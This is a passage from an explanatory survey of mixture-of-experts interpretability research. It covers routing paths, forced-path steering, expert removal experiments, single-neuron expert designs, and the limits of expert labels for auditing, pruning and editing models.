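Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that individual experts respond to unrelated things. They argue that a single meaning appears instead in the path, which is the sequence of experts a token visits in successive layers.

They begin by splitting each hidden state into two parts at right angles:

$$x = x_{\text{vis}} + x_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

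The router's scores depend only on $x_{\text{vis}}$. For example, with 128 experts and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, the router can respond to at most 128 directions, and the remaining 1,920 or more have no effect on selection in that layer. The selected experts still receive the full hidden state.

Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on each part in six models. Those trained on the visible part correctly predicted the current layer's leading expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35%. Those trained on the blind part correctly predicted the next layer's leading expert about 65 to 75% of the time. Each layer therefore seems to sort tokens by different features from the previous layer, using information that the previous router ignored.

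The blind part also predicted the current expert about 67% of the time, although it can't influence that choice. Studies that match experts to categories can therefore mislead, because a property can correlate with the choice of expert without the router using it. Language, word identity and position in the text were mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers, so an expert that receives mostly Spanish may be responding to something else common in those texts.

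One study ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b and recorded each token's path, the sequence of leading experts across nine middle layers. Tokens with identical paths often had similar meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea, and another contained brand names. In Qwen3, the colon followed different paths in a clock time, before a list and in a Python type annotation.

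Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so two tokens with the same path must have been similar at all nine layers, and it is unsurprising that such tokens form coherent groups. Ye and colleagues made a fairer comparison by clustering the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state in the same way. An automated judge found at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases. Groups from the blind part were mostly repetitions of one word, with an average of 1.1 different words or word pieces in every ten tokens. The average was 1.4 for the whole state and 4.3 for the visible part, whose groups contained different words with similar functions.

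Ye and colleagues may be describing the same experts as Herbst and colleagues from a different angle. An expert can have a clear role in the 20 passages where it has the most effect and a mixture of minor roles elsewhere. Scoring each label on a random sample of everything the expert processes would help settle this.

### Forcing a token onto a path

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether a token's path through the experts affects what Qwen3-30B-A3B writes, which grouping tokens by path doesn't show. They recorded the experts that the router most often chose for a concept's words, then added 8 to those experts' scores in 16 middle layers while the model wrote. The hidden state entering the first altered layer was unchanged, so any effect came from the choice and weighting of experts.

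Forcing the colon of a type annotation onto the path of experts used for clock times, in a wider band of layers, raised the share of digits in the model's output from 9% to 79%, in place of Python types. When the colon was forced onto a path of random experts, the share was 2%.

A routing path built from Chinese religious words made English religious words about seven times as likely as under a random path, so the path reflected meaning shared across the two languages. But the total probability of those English words was still only 0.8%. The path for money also raised the probability of money words, but the model wrote no more of them than with a random path. Of nine concepts, religion and money responded strongly, law weakly and the other six unreliably. Promoting the path for nature made religious words more likely and nature words less likely.

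The contrast between format and topic may come from repetition. Forcing the path for only the first four generated tokens still produced 60% digits, because each digit makes another more likely. Words about religion or money may not reinforce themselves in this way.

The added points also gave the forced experts unusual influence, raising a leading expert's routing weight from about 0.42, which is normal in this model, to about 0.96. With a nominal weight of 0.42, the religion experts still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as normal (95% interval 1.44 to 9.82), but the effect was not statistically clear on a separate list of religious words. The effect disappeared at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts. A path can therefore push the output towards a topic without being the model's usual way of producing text on that topic.

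### Removing experts

Removal tests come closer to showing what the model depends on. Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time and measured MMLU accuracy.

| Layer with suppressed committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The damage is severe, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare it with the effect of removing random experts or others used equally often. Even among the questions it answered, the altered model was right only 5 to 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It had lost more than subject knowledge, perhaps also the ability to answer in the required form.

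Hu and colleagues instead reduced the influence of domain experts, typically by multiplying their router scores by a factor such as 0.8. On sentiment analysis, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 43.1% and DeepSeek-MoE's from 60.8% to 55.6%. These experts therefore matter for the task, but the drop would show specialisation only if the same change left other tasks mostly unharmed and if weakening other experts that process as many tokens lowered accuracy less. Multiplying by a factor below 1 is also an awkward way to weaken an expert, because it raises negative scores.

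Athmaram and colleagues ran a matched comparison on 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts about religion. They compared the effect of removing one religion expert, which the router had chosen by itself, with the effect of removing another expert. The probability of religious words differed by −0.26 percentage points, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.04. After they matched the experts by output size, the difference was −0.09 points, again with an interval that included zero.

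Other experts may have compensated for the missing one. In *From Observation to Intervention*, removing most of the selected experts from an early OLMoE layer also did little harm. Removing a whole path would be a more informative test, but it would need an equally large path for another topic as a comparison.

### A small model designed for inspection

Another approach is to build experts that are simple enough to read directly. *The Illusion of Specialization* cites MoE-X, a design that constrains experts to take on interpretable roles. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, went further and reduced each expert to a single neuron:

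$$E_i(x) = u_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x)$$

Each expert reads the hidden state along one direction, $w_i$, and writes along one direction, $u_i$. Comparing $u_i$ with the model's output vocabulary shows which words the expert makes more likely. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top ten words for every expert in a model with about 80 million weights and 8,192 experts in eight layers. About 15% of the experts had a single clear theme, such as European capitals or number words. Another 8% turned one kind of word into another, 12% mostly handled very common tokens and formatting debris, and 65% were moderately mixed. These counts don't support their description of the experts as "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has one meaning. An expert that writes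 in one direction can still promote several unrelated words that lie near that direction.

Blocking one expert for words about time lowered the probability of those words by 33.7%, and blocking one for words about places lowered theirs by 23.2%. Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts changed nothing, but that is a weak control. The model runs about 12 of the 1,024 experts in each layer on a token, so a random expert was nearly always idle already. Blocking a different expert that was running would have been a better comparison.

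The model with the readable router had a perplexity of 33.93, about 4% higher than the 32.76 of a version with an ordinary linear router. Steering also worked with the linear router, but Ternovtsii and Bilak had to find suitable experts by recording the experts' activity instead of reading them from the router. Both versions are tiny by current standards and were trained only on Wikipedia articles, so the increase in perplexity and the share of readable experts may differ in a large model.

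### Using labels to audit, prune or edit a model

An auditor can use an expert's label as a hypothesis about where to look. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative, checking them by removing experts and by using unfamiliar inputs, and never relying on them alone as evidence of safety. An auditor also can't infer from an inactive "religion" expert that the model isn't using information about religion. Other experts may be processing it, and the part of the hidden state that doesn't affect routing still carries information from layer to layer.

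Routing records can be useful without any labels. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routers became less confident when they shuffled or reversed the words of a text, so low confidence might help flag unusual inputs. They also cite security research in which expert choices leaked information about users' queries. Routing records stored for an audit may therefore contain private information.

Pruning needs to be tested on text the model generates, because the experiment with gpt-oss-20b shows that experts can look dispensable on prompts but matter during generation. Keeping only experts labelled with a chosen subject would also be risky, since that could remove experts that handle grammar or the form of an answer. Labels can help in choosing which experts to try removing, but the only way to tell whether they are dispensable is to measure the loss after removing them.

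Editing has the most direct support, though mainly in the small model. When Ternovtsii and Bilak rewrote the output direction of one expert for places, the probability of place names fell by 45.8% on relevant prompts and didn't change on control prompts. Combining interventions weakened the effect. Steering towards a time expert alone raised the probability of time words by 567%. The increase was still 513% after adding a number expert in another layer, but only 41% after adding a place expert in the same layer as the time expert. In Qwen3, a forced path reliably changed the format of the text but not its topic, and Athmaram and colleagues got weaker or no effects for religion in three other models. An editor would have to test each change in the model being edited, both on the target topic and on everything the edit is supposed to leave unchanged.
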